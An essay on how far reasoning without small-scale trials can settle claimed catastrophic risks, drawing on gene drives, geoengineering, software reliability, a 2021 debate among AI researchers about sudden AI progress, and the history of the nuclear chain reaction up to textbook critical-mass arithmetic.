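# Can armchair reasoning rule out technological dangers that cannot be tried at small scale?

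## What it means for a danger to have no small-scale prototype

Engineers usually find out how a new technology fails by building a small or weak version, watching it break and changing the design. A few proposed technologies can't be tested this way. When someone argues that one of them could cause a catastrophe, a government or laboratory has to decide whether to go ahead, with no harmless way to test the claim. Physicists faced that decision before the first atomic bomb test and before they switched on new particle colliders. Biologists face it now over mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life), and researchers disagree about whether advanced AI belongs in the same group.

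Without a small-scale trial, people have to judge the danger by arguing from general principles and whatever data they already have. The dispute is over how much such an argument can establish, and in particular whether it can ever justify ignoring a warning about the danger.

### Harmlessness and resemblance

A small-scale prototype is a version weak enough to fail harmlessly and similar enough to the full technology to predict its behaviour. Meeting the first condition makes the second harder to meet, because the easiest way to make a dangerous technology harmless is to leave out whatever makes it dangerous.

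The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) give a usable test of harmlessness in *Society as a laboratory*. A laboratory trial is contained if the experimenters can reverse or interrupt it, or if its effects outside the laboratory are small enough to neglect. They admit that real experiments only approximate this. When a trial fails the test badly, society at large becomes the laboratory. Their example is the release of genetically modified bacteria, where only the release can finally settle whether the bacteria harm the environment.

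Even a mild trial can fail to resemble full-scale use. Solar geoengineering is the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight away, and an obvious first step would be to try it briefly. MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, simulated dimming the sun in cycles lasting from 2 to 64 years. Over India, the change in rainfall per degree of cooling was about six times larger in the 2-year cycle than in the 64-year one. So anyone who predicted the long-term effect on the monsoon directly from a short trial would greatly overestimate it.

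### Why a prototype may be lacking

Some effects appear only above a threshold. A lump of uranium smaller than the critical mass doesn't explode even weakly. When a danger works this way, small versions are harmless, but that is no evidence about whether a large one would be.

Other dangers spread by themselves, so one copy is already the full hazard. Mirror bacteria raise this worry, and gene drives are the case biologists have studied most. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that copies itself into the matching chromosome, so that well over half of an animal's offspring can inherit it. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, wrote that releasing a self-propagating drive "isn't a trial – it's deployment". In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol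 Tool*, however, a scientific working group recommended small first releases at geographically isolated sites, while granting that nobody could guarantee containment. Esvelt objects that one egg-carrying mosquito in a vehicle defeats the isolation, and that people have smuggled organisms past strict border controls.

One substitute is the localized drive, which Esvelt favours. It becomes ten or a hundred times more common near the release site and then dies away. *Integral gene drives for population replacement* describes an even more cautious first step, releasing mosquitoes with the useful gene but no drive to see how they fare in the wild. These trials can reveal a lot about the inserted gene and its local effects, but they can't directly show how far a self-propagating drive would travel, which is the part people worry about.

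A third obstacle is that some systems exist only at full size. The physicist Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), pointed out that manufacturers usually build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine, but nobody builds a trial Aswan Dam. A trial dam might stand for 100 years, so it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to show before starting the next one. The atmosphere is the extreme case. In The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, the philosopher Martin Bunzl contrasts it with a vaccine, which doctors can try on one person without risk to everyone else, whereas no one can "tent off part of the atmosphere".

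Finally, a failure may be too rare to observe in any feasible number of trials. Reactor accidents are the best-known example, but the arithmetic is simplest for aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that should fail no more than once in a billion 10-hour missions. Its mean time to failure is then about 10 billion hours, so with ten copies running non-stop, the expected wait for a single failure is about 114,000 years. Weinberg gives the example of an experiment to detect directly, at 95% confidence, whether a low radiation dose raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, which would need about 8 billion mice. In these cases each trial may be harmless and closely resemble the real thing, but nobody can run enough of them.

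### Armchair reasoning is not a priori reasoning

When no prototype exists, people can still judge a danger by armchair reasoning, which draws on general principles, including all of established physics, and any existing data, without a new test of the technology itself. People often call this a priori reasoning, but strictly, that term means reasoning from logic and mathematics alone. A priori reasoning can expose a contradiction or an error in a calculation, but it can't establish whether a uranium nucleus splits.

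Gene drives show how much this can deliver. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, asked whether a drive would spread from a small release. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its offspring. If the drive converts the partner chromosome with probability $P$, the share rises to $(1+P)/2$, which is $1+P$ times the normal share. Carriers may also be less healthy, with reproductive success $f$ relative to wild animals. A rare drive therefore tends to increase when

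$$f(1+P) > 1.$$

Given the rules of inheritance, that much is close to pure mathematics. Seeing the danger also requires laboratory data, in which $P$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.99 across reported drives. Even at 0.37, the condition holds unless carriers lose more than about 27% of their reproductive success. The researchers then simulated small populations, where chance can wipe out a newcomer, and included mutations that make animals resistant to the drive. Resistance kept the drive from taking over completely, but the drive still spread widely. At the middling efficiency they tried, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 nearly guaranteed an invasion. The researchers learned this without a field release, but their model leaves out local ecology, and they limit the result to drives meant to alter a population rather than shrink it.

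The German physicist Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, traced the weakness of this kind of reasoning to the difference between laws of nature and the conditions to which they apply. Newton's law covers every falling apple, but to predict the fall of one particular apple, a physicist has to measure its position and momentum, and measurement is never complete. Engineers normally make up for the missing information by trial and error, which Häfele thought unacceptable for reactor safety.

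Reactor engineers instead test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. These tests provide component evidence, which covers the separate steps a danger needs but not the whole. This evidence helps, but combining the results requires an assumption about how the parts interact. Engineers can rely less on that assumption by testing larger and larger assemblies, but Häfele saw a drawback there too. At the extreme, a full-scale test shows only that one device worked at one place and time.

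Häfele's argument is strongest for systems with many interacting parts and much weaker where a single general law settles the question. For example, conservation of energy rules out an explosion that would have to release more energy than its ingredients contain, whatever the exact state of the pumps.

### Dismissed, bounded or undecided

With an argument of that last kind, we can dismiss a danger, meaning that no credible route to the harm remains and nobody needs to take precautions. Trials alone can't justify this because, as Weinberg put it, no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless.

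Trials without a failure give an upper limit on the probability of failure, not an estimate of it. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 1,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the probability is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The true figure could still be 0.2% or zero, so it is a mistake to quote 0.3% as the risk.

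Prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed to bound a risk. A maker of driverless cars using the classical method needs about 275 million miles without a death to support a limit of roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes a Bayesian method that needs only 69 million in one example, because it also counts assessors' confidence in the cars' safety before the driving began. That confidence replaces the other 206 million miles of testing, so the strength of the result depends on how well the confidence was justified.

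Smaller trials can also set bounds on some dangers that seem impossible to test in advance. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that a ten-year geoengineering trial could be informative at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, contrary to the claim that only full-scale use could test it. Such a trial could show with 90% confidence that the temperature response was no more than 1.5 °C above its estimated value. No short trial could detect effects that emerge only over many decades, such as shifts in ocean circulation.

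For those dangers the verdict is undecided, because the argument neither rules out the danger nor puts a useful upper limit on it. Häfele expected debates about residual reactor risk to stay inconclusive for this reason. Harvey Brooks, replying to Weinberg in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separated questions that science can't answer in principle from those it can't answer yet. Delay may help with questions science can't answer yet, but decisions that depend on questions it can't answer in principle will be just as uncertain in ten years.

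When an expert calculates that an accident has a tiny probability, the figure is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg stressed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). A flaw in the theory, model or calculation can be far more likely than the accident itself.

### Two kinds of error, and a worked example

A decision-maker can go wrong by dismissing a real danger (a false dismissal) or by acting on a warning about one that isn't real (a false alarm). Butler and Finelli describe the same two errors in software testing, where the tester may accept a bad system or reject a good one.

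False alarms sometimes do little harm, but they can also delay technology that could save lives. Esvelt opposes releasing self-propagating drives as a trial, yet he calls a single day of unnecessary delay in this field "a moral catastrophe" because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of children a year. He complains that years of technical progress have led to no field trials, partly because critics raise worries about localized drives that apply only to self-propagating ones.

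Nobody has time to investigate every warning, so people use filters, which are general rules for dismissing a claimed danger before anyone examines its details. People who use one popular filter, the prototype filter, assume that a new technology will not do enormous harm at first, because new technologies start out weak. A stricter filter reduces false alarms but increases false dismissals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common real dangers are among the warnings and how much harm each kind of error does.

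People usually estimate how common such dangers are by picking a reference class, the group of past cases whose record supplies the probability for a new one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 new technologies turn out to be capable of catastrophe. When someone warns about a new technology, a sensible observer who knows nothing else about it starts with a 1% probability that it is capable of catastrophe.

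Now the observer learns something specific: the process, once started, feeds itself. Suppose that 80% of the catastrophic technologies have this feature and only 4% of the harmless ones do. Of the 10 dangerous technologies, 8 have it. Of the 990 harmless ones, about 40 have it. The new technology is one of these 48, so the probability that it is dangerous is 8 in 48, or about 17%. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

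$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.80}{0.04} = \frac{20}{99},$$

which is the same 17%. One fact about the mechanism has outweighed most of the reassurance from the historical record. The danger is still probably not real, but few people would ignore a one-in-six chance of catastrophe.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. If 40% of harmless technologies also feed themselves, the feature hardly distinguishes the two groups, and the probability rises only to about 2%. If the feature distinguishes them as well as before but the starting probability is 0.1%, the result is also about 2%. So someone who emphasizes the historical record and someone who emphasizes the mechanism can both be reasoning correctly but disagree about the numbers, which neither has measured well.

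The starting figure is especially hard to settle because it depends on the choice of reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he counts as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem eases for someone who makes many predictions, because cases where two models disagree can reveal errors in at least one of them. The problem remains for a single prediction, such as a forecast about one unprecedented technology.

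Even people who agree on the class can disagree about the count. *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online debate, used a starting figure of 5% for sudden large jumps in technology. In a comment, one reader reported a tally of past inventions that gave a much higher rate. The reader's candidates included the Bessemer process for making steel and the printing press, though the reader noted that the story behind the printing press was probably wrong.

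## A superbomb foretold in 1800: the argument against the prototype filter

Anyone who uses the prototype filter thinks the record of past inventions is enough to dismiss a warning about a new one. In 2021, during a series of online discussions about how suddenly AI might become powerful, a group of AI researchers debated whether that is reasonable. A good part of one discussion, *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, is about what a thoughtful person in 1800 could have known about a future bomb.

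### The view under discussion

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected AI to improve gradually. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought this expectation came from a general view of technology. In this view, new technologies first appear at small scale and as poor prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. They make a big difference to the world only after a lot of investment and research, as aircraft did over the following decades.

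In an earlier session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had discussed a qualification that makes this view harder to refute. Christiano expects steady progress only in quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was trying to increase the height a machine could fly, so a sudden jump in that height in 1903 doesn't count against his view.

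*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a later summary of the debate, also quotes Christiano's reason for expecting the pattern to hold. He said it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is almost as good, someone will build it first. In the debate itself (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he concluded that before any system that could end the world, there would be earlier systems that could do practically the same thing, only more slowly.

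The weak point is the condition that the worse version be almost as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance much more abruptly, gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. He said a pile that almost worked existed about an hour earlier. But it did much less than the finished reactor, so it gave people very little warning.

A prototype can also be poor compared with later versions but far more powerful than anything before it. Thomas Savery patented his steam pump in 1698, and Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limit on an engine's efficiency only in 1824. In the 126 years between, engineers improved a feeble machine largely by trial and error, as the filter would lead us to expect. The Hiroshima bomb was a poor prototype too, because less than 2% of its uranium underwent fission, but it exploded with roughly 2,000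 times the force of the largest conventional bomb of the war. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same distinction about AI. He agreed that the first systems with general intelligence would be worse than later ones, but saw no reason to expect them to be unimpressive compared with everything before them.

Christiano put the probability of a sudden AI takeoff at about 30%, according to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*. He therefore allowed for exceptions to his pattern, and Bensinger's argument counts against a stricter rule than the one Christiano followed.

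### The alien's message

Bensinger posed a thought experiment to Christiano and colleagues. In 1800, an alien tells someone that totally new physics will eventually let humans build a bomb powerful enough to level at least a city, and the person believes it. How likely is it that this bomb will also destroy the Earth, by igniting the atmosphere or in some other way?

He used the question for a reductio, an argument that shows a rule leads to a conclusion nobody should accept. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

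1. The prototype filter draws only on the general record of inventions, so it covers a bomb as much as a boat.
2. In 1800 that record supported the filter about as well as it does today, since no invention had come close to destroying the world.
3. Someone who trusted the filter in 1800 would therefore have been almost certain that the bomb would spare the Earth.
4. Nobody in 1800 had good grounds for near-certainty, because the effects of the bomb depend on physics that nobody yet knew.
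5. So the filter can make people confident without good grounds, and they shouldn't dismiss a danger on its authority alone.

Bensinger defended the fourth premise by saying that a bomb's output is a physics question. He thought the history of boat and building sizes hardly matters once we know that the bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder.

Bensinger acknowledged that nuclear weapons did not destroy the Earth. That outcome doesn't defend the filter, because the argument is about how confident the listener could reasonably have been in 1800. Someone who eats an unfamiliar wild mushroom and feels fine the next day still had no good reason to think it was safe before eating it. Bensinger allowed that some evidence or method available in 1800 might have led a careful person to suspect that the Earth would survive, but he thought this would have been "a suspicion, not a confident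 claim".

Physics already known in 1800 could have helped with part of the question. Henry Cavendish had measured the density of the Earth in 1798, so a listener could in principle have used Newton's law of gravity to estimate the energy needed to pull the planet apart. It is about $2 \times 10^{32}$ joules, more than a billion billion times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A weapon strong enough to level a city would have to be vastly more powerful than expected to destroy the Earth by blast alone. But a bomb that set off a self-sustaining fire in the air would need only enough energy to ignite it, and nobody in 1800 could rule out such a fire. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed the same ambiguity during the exchange. He had taken Bensinger to be asking whether the blast would be much bigger than expected, and then saw that the wording also fitted an unrelated side effect.

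An older version of the argument appears in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), where a Dutch ambassador tells the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes becomes so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replies that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then, but now he is sure the man is lying. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume discusses a similar case, an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" in asking for very strong testimony, but denied that ice contradicted his experience, since he had never seen water in a cold country. In a footnote, Hume added that water hardens all at once at the freezing point rather than gradually as it gets colder, so reasoning by analogy misleads people in warm climates. Reports of ice could reasonably astonish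 them, but they couldn't reasonably be positive about what water does in a Russian winter. By Hume's reasoning, Bensinger's listener can doubt the claim, as the prince did, but can't be sure it is false, as Locke's king was.

We can also test the filter without the alien, by applying it to the atomic bomb. Suppose someone in 1800 had warned that a single bomb would one day destroy a city. All known bombs were small and had improved slowly, so anyone using the filter would have wrongly rejected the warning. Some people still reasoned this way much later, when far more physics was known. In 1945, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said of the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

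In this version we know the outcome, so we can point to a definite false dismissal. The drawback is that we chose the example after seeing the result. The alien's message avoids relying on hindsight, but the argument then depends entirely on the fourth premise, and we cannot use any later event to check whether someone in 1800 had good grounds for confidence.

### Starting at 5%

Shah thought that a low probability in 1800 could be quite reasonable. Suppose that in field after field, new discoveries rarely have an immediate large effect. We could conclude that the fields are unrelated, so the pattern has no bearing on the next field. Or we could conclude that the pattern probably has a common cause we haven't identified, which we should expect to keep operating until we learn otherwise. Bensinger accepted this appeal to an unknown cause as a valid form of argument, but he doubted that it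 was strong enough to make a sudden jump look absurd.

Shah then supposed that 1 technology in 20 has made a sudden jump or had an immediate large impact on the world. In 1800, he said, we would start with a probability of about 5% that the first city-levelling bomb will destroy the Earth, and revise it as we learned how the bomb worked. He agreed that "totally new physics" was an important detail that should move us away from 5%. If, to use an invented figure, new physics were ten times as common among technologies that make such jumps as among the rest, the odds would rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%.

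Shah attributed the thought experiment's force to the new physics rather than the size of the target. Nobody would have expected anything special to happen when conventional bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium, because the explosive doesn't behave differently at that size. If a city-levelling bomb were simply a larger conventional bomb, the record of progressively larger bombs would be a good guide to its effects.

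Bensinger replied that this kind of general record stops mattering once we know what sort of thing we're dealing with. He compared people who keep consulting it to a customer in a bookshop who worries that it may not have the book he wants because most shops don't sell books.

Shah answered with his own example, in which a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. We know only that Alice is a real person with a home in the United States. Our only evidence about the claim is that most people don't keep such things, but we can still give it a probability below 10% and bet on that estimate against people who know no more than we do. If we learn that Alice loves Halloween, the probability should rise a little. If she runs a haunted house every Halloween, it should rise a lot, and if we visit and see the skeleton, it goes to nearly 100%. The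 starting estimate was reasonable even though it used no information specific to Alice.

Both comparisons work for the situations they describe. The customer already knows the decisive fact, while in Alice's case we know almost nothing. The alien's listener is somewhere in between, knowing that the old physics doesn't apply but not what will replace it. Real warnings differ from Alice's case in another way too. Shah specified a random generator so that the mere existence of the claim would tell us nothing, but a physicist who warns about a new explosive has usually noticed something. (On the other hand, people also repeat frightening claims because they are frightening.)

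Shah's 5% also has a gap, because the 1 in 20 counts technologies that made some sudden, large difference, and few of those differences were on the scale of destroying a planet. Shah raised this himself in a later comment on the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, replying to the reader whose tally of inventions had given a much higher rate of jumps. He wrote that destroying the Earth the first time anyone can destroy a city would be a far bigger jump than those on the reader's list. This and other considerations, most of them specific to AI, would put his own figure for AI well below 5% if he ignored the chance that his reasoning was wrong.

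Even so, 5% is far too high to dismiss the danger. About a billion people were alive in 1800, so a 5% chance of destroying the Earth comes to 50 million expected deaths. Any government that believed the figure would have wanted someone to check the physics before anyone detonated the bomb. The reductio therefore counts much more against the prototype filter than against Shah's method, because the filter would have ended the inquiry, while Shah's method gives the listener a low starting probability and a reason to investigate.

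Speaking of AI, Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave a sudden breakthrough a 25% chance and thought Yudkowsky's confidence of around 90% was crazy. But he was confused by a figure like 5% that rested only on the general efficiency of the field. He allowed that a detailed model of how intelligence works could justify that much confidence, so he was objecting to the grounds for the figure at least as much as to its size.

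### The clue in the Sun

Bensinger also suggested a more informative message, in which the alien says the bomb will use processes rather like those in the Sun. Shah replied that someone who thought the Sun was just a very big ordinary fire should stay at about 5%, and someone who knew it couldn't be one should go higher. He wasn't sure which described people in 1800.

In fact nobody could yet have settled the matter, because nobody knew how much heat the Sun gives off. Claude Pouillet and John Herschel made the first useful measurements in the late 1830s. After that the calculation is short. The Sun emits about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ watts for each kilogram of its mass, and burning coal releases about $3 \times 10^{7}$ joules per kilogram. Even with unlimited free oxygen, a Sun made of coal would last only

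$$\frac{3 \times 10^{7}}{2 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

Gravity better explains the Sun's heat, because a ball of gas heats up as it contracts. Lord Kelvin calculated that contraction could have kept the Sun shining for tens of millions of years, but many geologists thought the Earth was much older.

In Sammy Martin's dialogue *Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives*, which is built around this clue, two researchers in the late 19th century argue about the future of bombs. The Gradualist thinks the great breakthrough has already happened, with black powder and then dynamite, and expects only small improvements. The Catastrophist points to the Sun as proof that a far greater source of energy exists. The Gradualist answers that the Sun may be only a heap of gas heated by gravity. In that case, people would have to pile up gas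 on the scale of a star to make use of this energy source, and they would get there gradually.

The Catastrophist then cites Kelvin's calculation of how long gravity could have powered the Sun. If the Earth has existed for longer than that, an unknown energy source must be powering the Sun. It would be a strange coincidence if this source, whenever people learned to use it, turned out to be about as powerful as the best ordinary explosives of the day. The Gradualist accepts the logic but doubts the calculation.

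This is good armchair reasoning, and it takes the Catastrophist a long way without any test of a bomb. But it leaves out how fast the energy is released, which matters a great deal for an explosive. Kilogram for kilogram, the Sun gives off several thousand times less heat than a human body. It shines so brightly because it is enormous, and it has lasted so long because it uses its fuel extremely slowly. A researcher in 1870 could therefore conclude that the Sun held far more energy than chemistry could explain, but not that anyone could release such energy in an instant. The possibility of a superbomb was still undecided, and a Gradualist already had no grounds for being sure that nothing much stronger than dynamite could exist.

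### What past inventions can still tell us

Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, thought that Bensinger underrated history. He listed three things that past inventions might teach us:

- Different fields may share features that make their progress similar.
- The record may show how much human effort and insight new technologies usually need.
- It may reveal habitual errors in our predictions, for example if people tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies.

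Ngo found Bensinger's case against relying on similarities between fields fairly compelling, although he thought there might be deep similarities that nobody yet understands. He mentioned the laws of statistics, which apply in many fields.

Bensinger didn't think that lessons about effort or bias helped the listener in 1800 either. Great leaps of insight may be rare, so that people usually find the route to a new weapon that needs the fewest of them, but the listener still couldn't infer from this how big an explosion either route would produce. Bensinger also wasn't sure that people overrate prototypes in general. Even if they do, he thought, the listener would learn more from a rough physics calculation than from a "tug-of-war" between two suspected biases.

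His reply about insight seems right for the size of the explosion but not for every question about the weapon. If large leaps are rare, a new weapon is more likely to come from a long and expensive programme than from one person's basement, so other people have a better chance of seeing it coming. Bensinger had already remarked that this depends on physics too. Because of facts about the physical world, a nuclear bomb required rare materials, many scientists and a great deal of industrial plant. Had those facts been different, a lone researcher might have been able to build one. Someone who doesn't yet know those facts can still reasonably use the history of other large inventions to guess at the timing and the cost.

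By the end, Shah said he agreed with Bensinger's answer to Ngo. Both now thought that the history of other inventions is of very little use for judging the power of a bomb that works by totally new physics. They still disagreed about whether advanced AI is like that. Shah guessed that it isn't, and said he would keep citing history to show that many new technologies involve nothing comparable. He also thought Ngo's point about effort and insight still held.

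That agreement is only about how to reason once we know that a technology depends on new physics. The alien gives us that information, but someone facing a real warning has to work it out, often from the details that a filter lets people skip.

### Start-ups, jetpacks and hindsight

Late in the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, worried about where Bensinger's reasoning would lead if people applied it consistently. If he gave more than a 5% chance to the kind of jumps Bensinger and Yudkowsky had in mind, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for a huge number of start-ups that say they are about to revolutionize their industries. Their stories often sound plausible too, and their success also depends on facts about some physical domain. He cited the investor Peter Thiel, who has made a great deal of money but has also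 backed many companies with grand plans for physical products. Karnofsky didn't think any of them had come close to achieving those plans.

Bensinger did not answer this in the discussion. He had said earlier that people should find it "bonkers" to expect a coffee start-up to take over the world, partly because it is so hard to think of how coffee could do it. That argument rules out claims with no mechanism, but it doesn't help with Karnofsky's start-ups, which usually have a mechanism that looks fine on paper.

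A better reply is that the alien has already settled the harder claim to establish. A founder claims that the product will work and that it will change the world if it does. The alien guarantees that the bomb will work, so the listener has to worry only about how far its effects will go. Bensinger made a similar point about a mad scientist building a city-destroying weapon in a basement. He thought nearly all of the improbability came from such a weapon existing at all, and that the basement lowered the probability only moderately.

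In real life nobody guarantees that a technology will work, so any estimate of its danger has to be reduced to account for the chance that it never will. If a proposed device has a 2% chance of working, and a 30% chance of being catastrophic if it does, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6%. I invented both numbers to illustrate how someone can agree with Bensinger about the superbomb and still think most start-ups are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

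Karnofsky's appeal to track records also has some force. If 60 comparable claims had all failed, we could reject an average success rate above 5%, by the rule that $n$ trials without a success support an upper limit of about $3/n$. But this limit on the average applies to a particular claim only if we have no good way of telling it apart from the other 59, and a calculation like Kelvin's might give us one. Karnofsky himself made an exception of this kind for AI, because he thought he had good reasons for believing that it might take over the world and that those reasons didn't carry over to a lot of other things.

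Another complaint, from a reader of Martin's dialogue, is that nuclear weapons are a cherry-picked example because we live in a world where they exist. A 19th-century Catastrophist could have argued in much the same way for personal jetpacks or routine travel to Mars, and would have been wrong. Martin replied that he wanted readers to set aside what they know about nuclear weapons and ask whether each side's arguments made sense at the time.

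Martin's reply is good enough for the reductio, because one clear exception refutes a rule that allows none. The complaint matters much more when estimating how often the filter goes wrong. That estimate would require a list of warnings that includes the forgotten ones. A count of sudden jumps in technology is no substitute, since most of them harmed nobody.

The atomic bomb is an imperfect exception to the filter. In the late 1940s the United States had few atomic bombs, and it is debatable whether they would have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union, which had just survived enormous losses. An overwhelming advantage would have required something like hundreds of hydrogen bombs on missiles, which took more than a decade to arrive. So the first bomb was a huge jump in explosive force but a smaller one in military power, and people who rely on the filter need to say in advance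 which quantity they expect to start small.

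## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

The atomic bomb depended on the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. People often cite the chain reaction as a discovery that experts had dismissed by armchair reasoning. They usually blame Ernest Rutherford for a 1933 speech and Enrico Fermi for a 1939 remark. Fermi deserves much less of the blame, and even Rutherford based his view on a sound calculation.

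### What Rutherford dismissed

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the next day's Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

He was discussing a particular method. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), and the proton needed only about 0.25 MeV. But at that energy only about one proton in a billion hit its mark, so the experimenters had to spend

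$$0.25 \text{ MeV} \times 10^9 = 2.5 \times 10^8 \text{ MeV}$$

to get 17 MeV back. They put in about 15 million times as much energy as they got out. The bloggers at Backreaction think the remark was perfectly reasonable in this context.

The calculation doesn't cover every method, though. Protons are positively charged, so nuclei repel them, and most lose their energy to electrons in the target. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's account of the meeting, reports the moonshine warning a few lines after a prediction that the neutron would be "a very powerful weapon of research". Rutherford had strong grounds for rejecting proton beams as a source of power, but he rejected atomic power altogether. In a version of his remarks published by his biographer A. S. Eve, he added that people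 would probably never control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

He may not have believed this. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the speech is a reason not to assume that an expert's public dismissal is sincere, and only weak evidence of how well experts judge unfamiliar dangers.

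The Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported that Rutherford also gave a broadcast lecture that autumn rejecting the popular theory that transmuting atoms might cause an explosion that would destroy the universe. The newspaper didn't give his reasons, but he was right, so this case counts in favour of expert dismissals if the moonshine speech counts against them.

### An idea without an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, was in London when he read about the speech. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply, because the experimenter would have to supply only the first few neutrons. Szilard had also read *The World Set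 Free*, an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy cities, so he understood what the idea might lead to.

Szilard's reasoning about chain reactions was correct, but it didn't show that any element could sustain one. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that its nucleus could break apart and release energy. But the published mass of helium, one of the expected fragments, turned out to be wrong, and beryllium is stable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that described the idea of a critical size. The application also listed uranium and thorium among the elements unstable enough to consider.

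Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements and thought £2,000 would pay for it. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried to find the money and failed. Szilard carried on with what he had, and in 1938 he ruled out indium as well. He had assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and on 21 December he wrote to them asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

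The next day Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, submitted a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process Frisch named fission. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realizing it.

It was understandable to think a chain reaction unlikely in mid-December 1938, since Leo Szilard, its keenest advocate, had just given up after five years. But his proposed survey of the elements would have included uranium, and a careful search for extra neutrons might have shown years earlier that a chain reaction was possible, for the price of a house or two.

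### Why a small lump doesn't explode a little

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor $k$, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission. If one generation contains $N_0$ fissions, the generation $n$ steps later contains

$$N_n = N_0 k^n.$$

Over 1,000 generations, the number of fissions per generation grows by a factor of about 21,000 if $k$ is 1.01 and shrinks by a factor of about 23,000 if $k$ is 0.99, so a 2% difference in $k$ determines whether the reaction runs away or dies out.

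In a bomb, $k$ is closer to 2, and a generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. About 80 doublings are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium, and they take less than a millionth of a second.

The size of the lump matters because neutrons that reach the surface escape. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a smaller share of the neutrons gets out. We can write

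$$k = k_\infty P,$$

where $k_\infty$ is the multiplication factor in an infinitely large mass and $P$ is the share of neutrons that don't escape. The critical mass is the amount of material at which $k$ reaches exactly 1. For a bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions most readily, it is about 50 kilograms. If $k_\infty$ is below 1, no amount of material is enough.

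Below the critical mass, each chain dies out. One initial fission leads on average to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

fissions, which is 10 when $k$ is 0.9. If stray neutrons start a million chains a second in such a lump, the resulting ten million fissions release about a third of a milliwatt. The lump doesn't even get noticeably warm, let alone explode weakly. Someone who tried ever larger lumps and watched only for explosions would see nothing at all until the last one.

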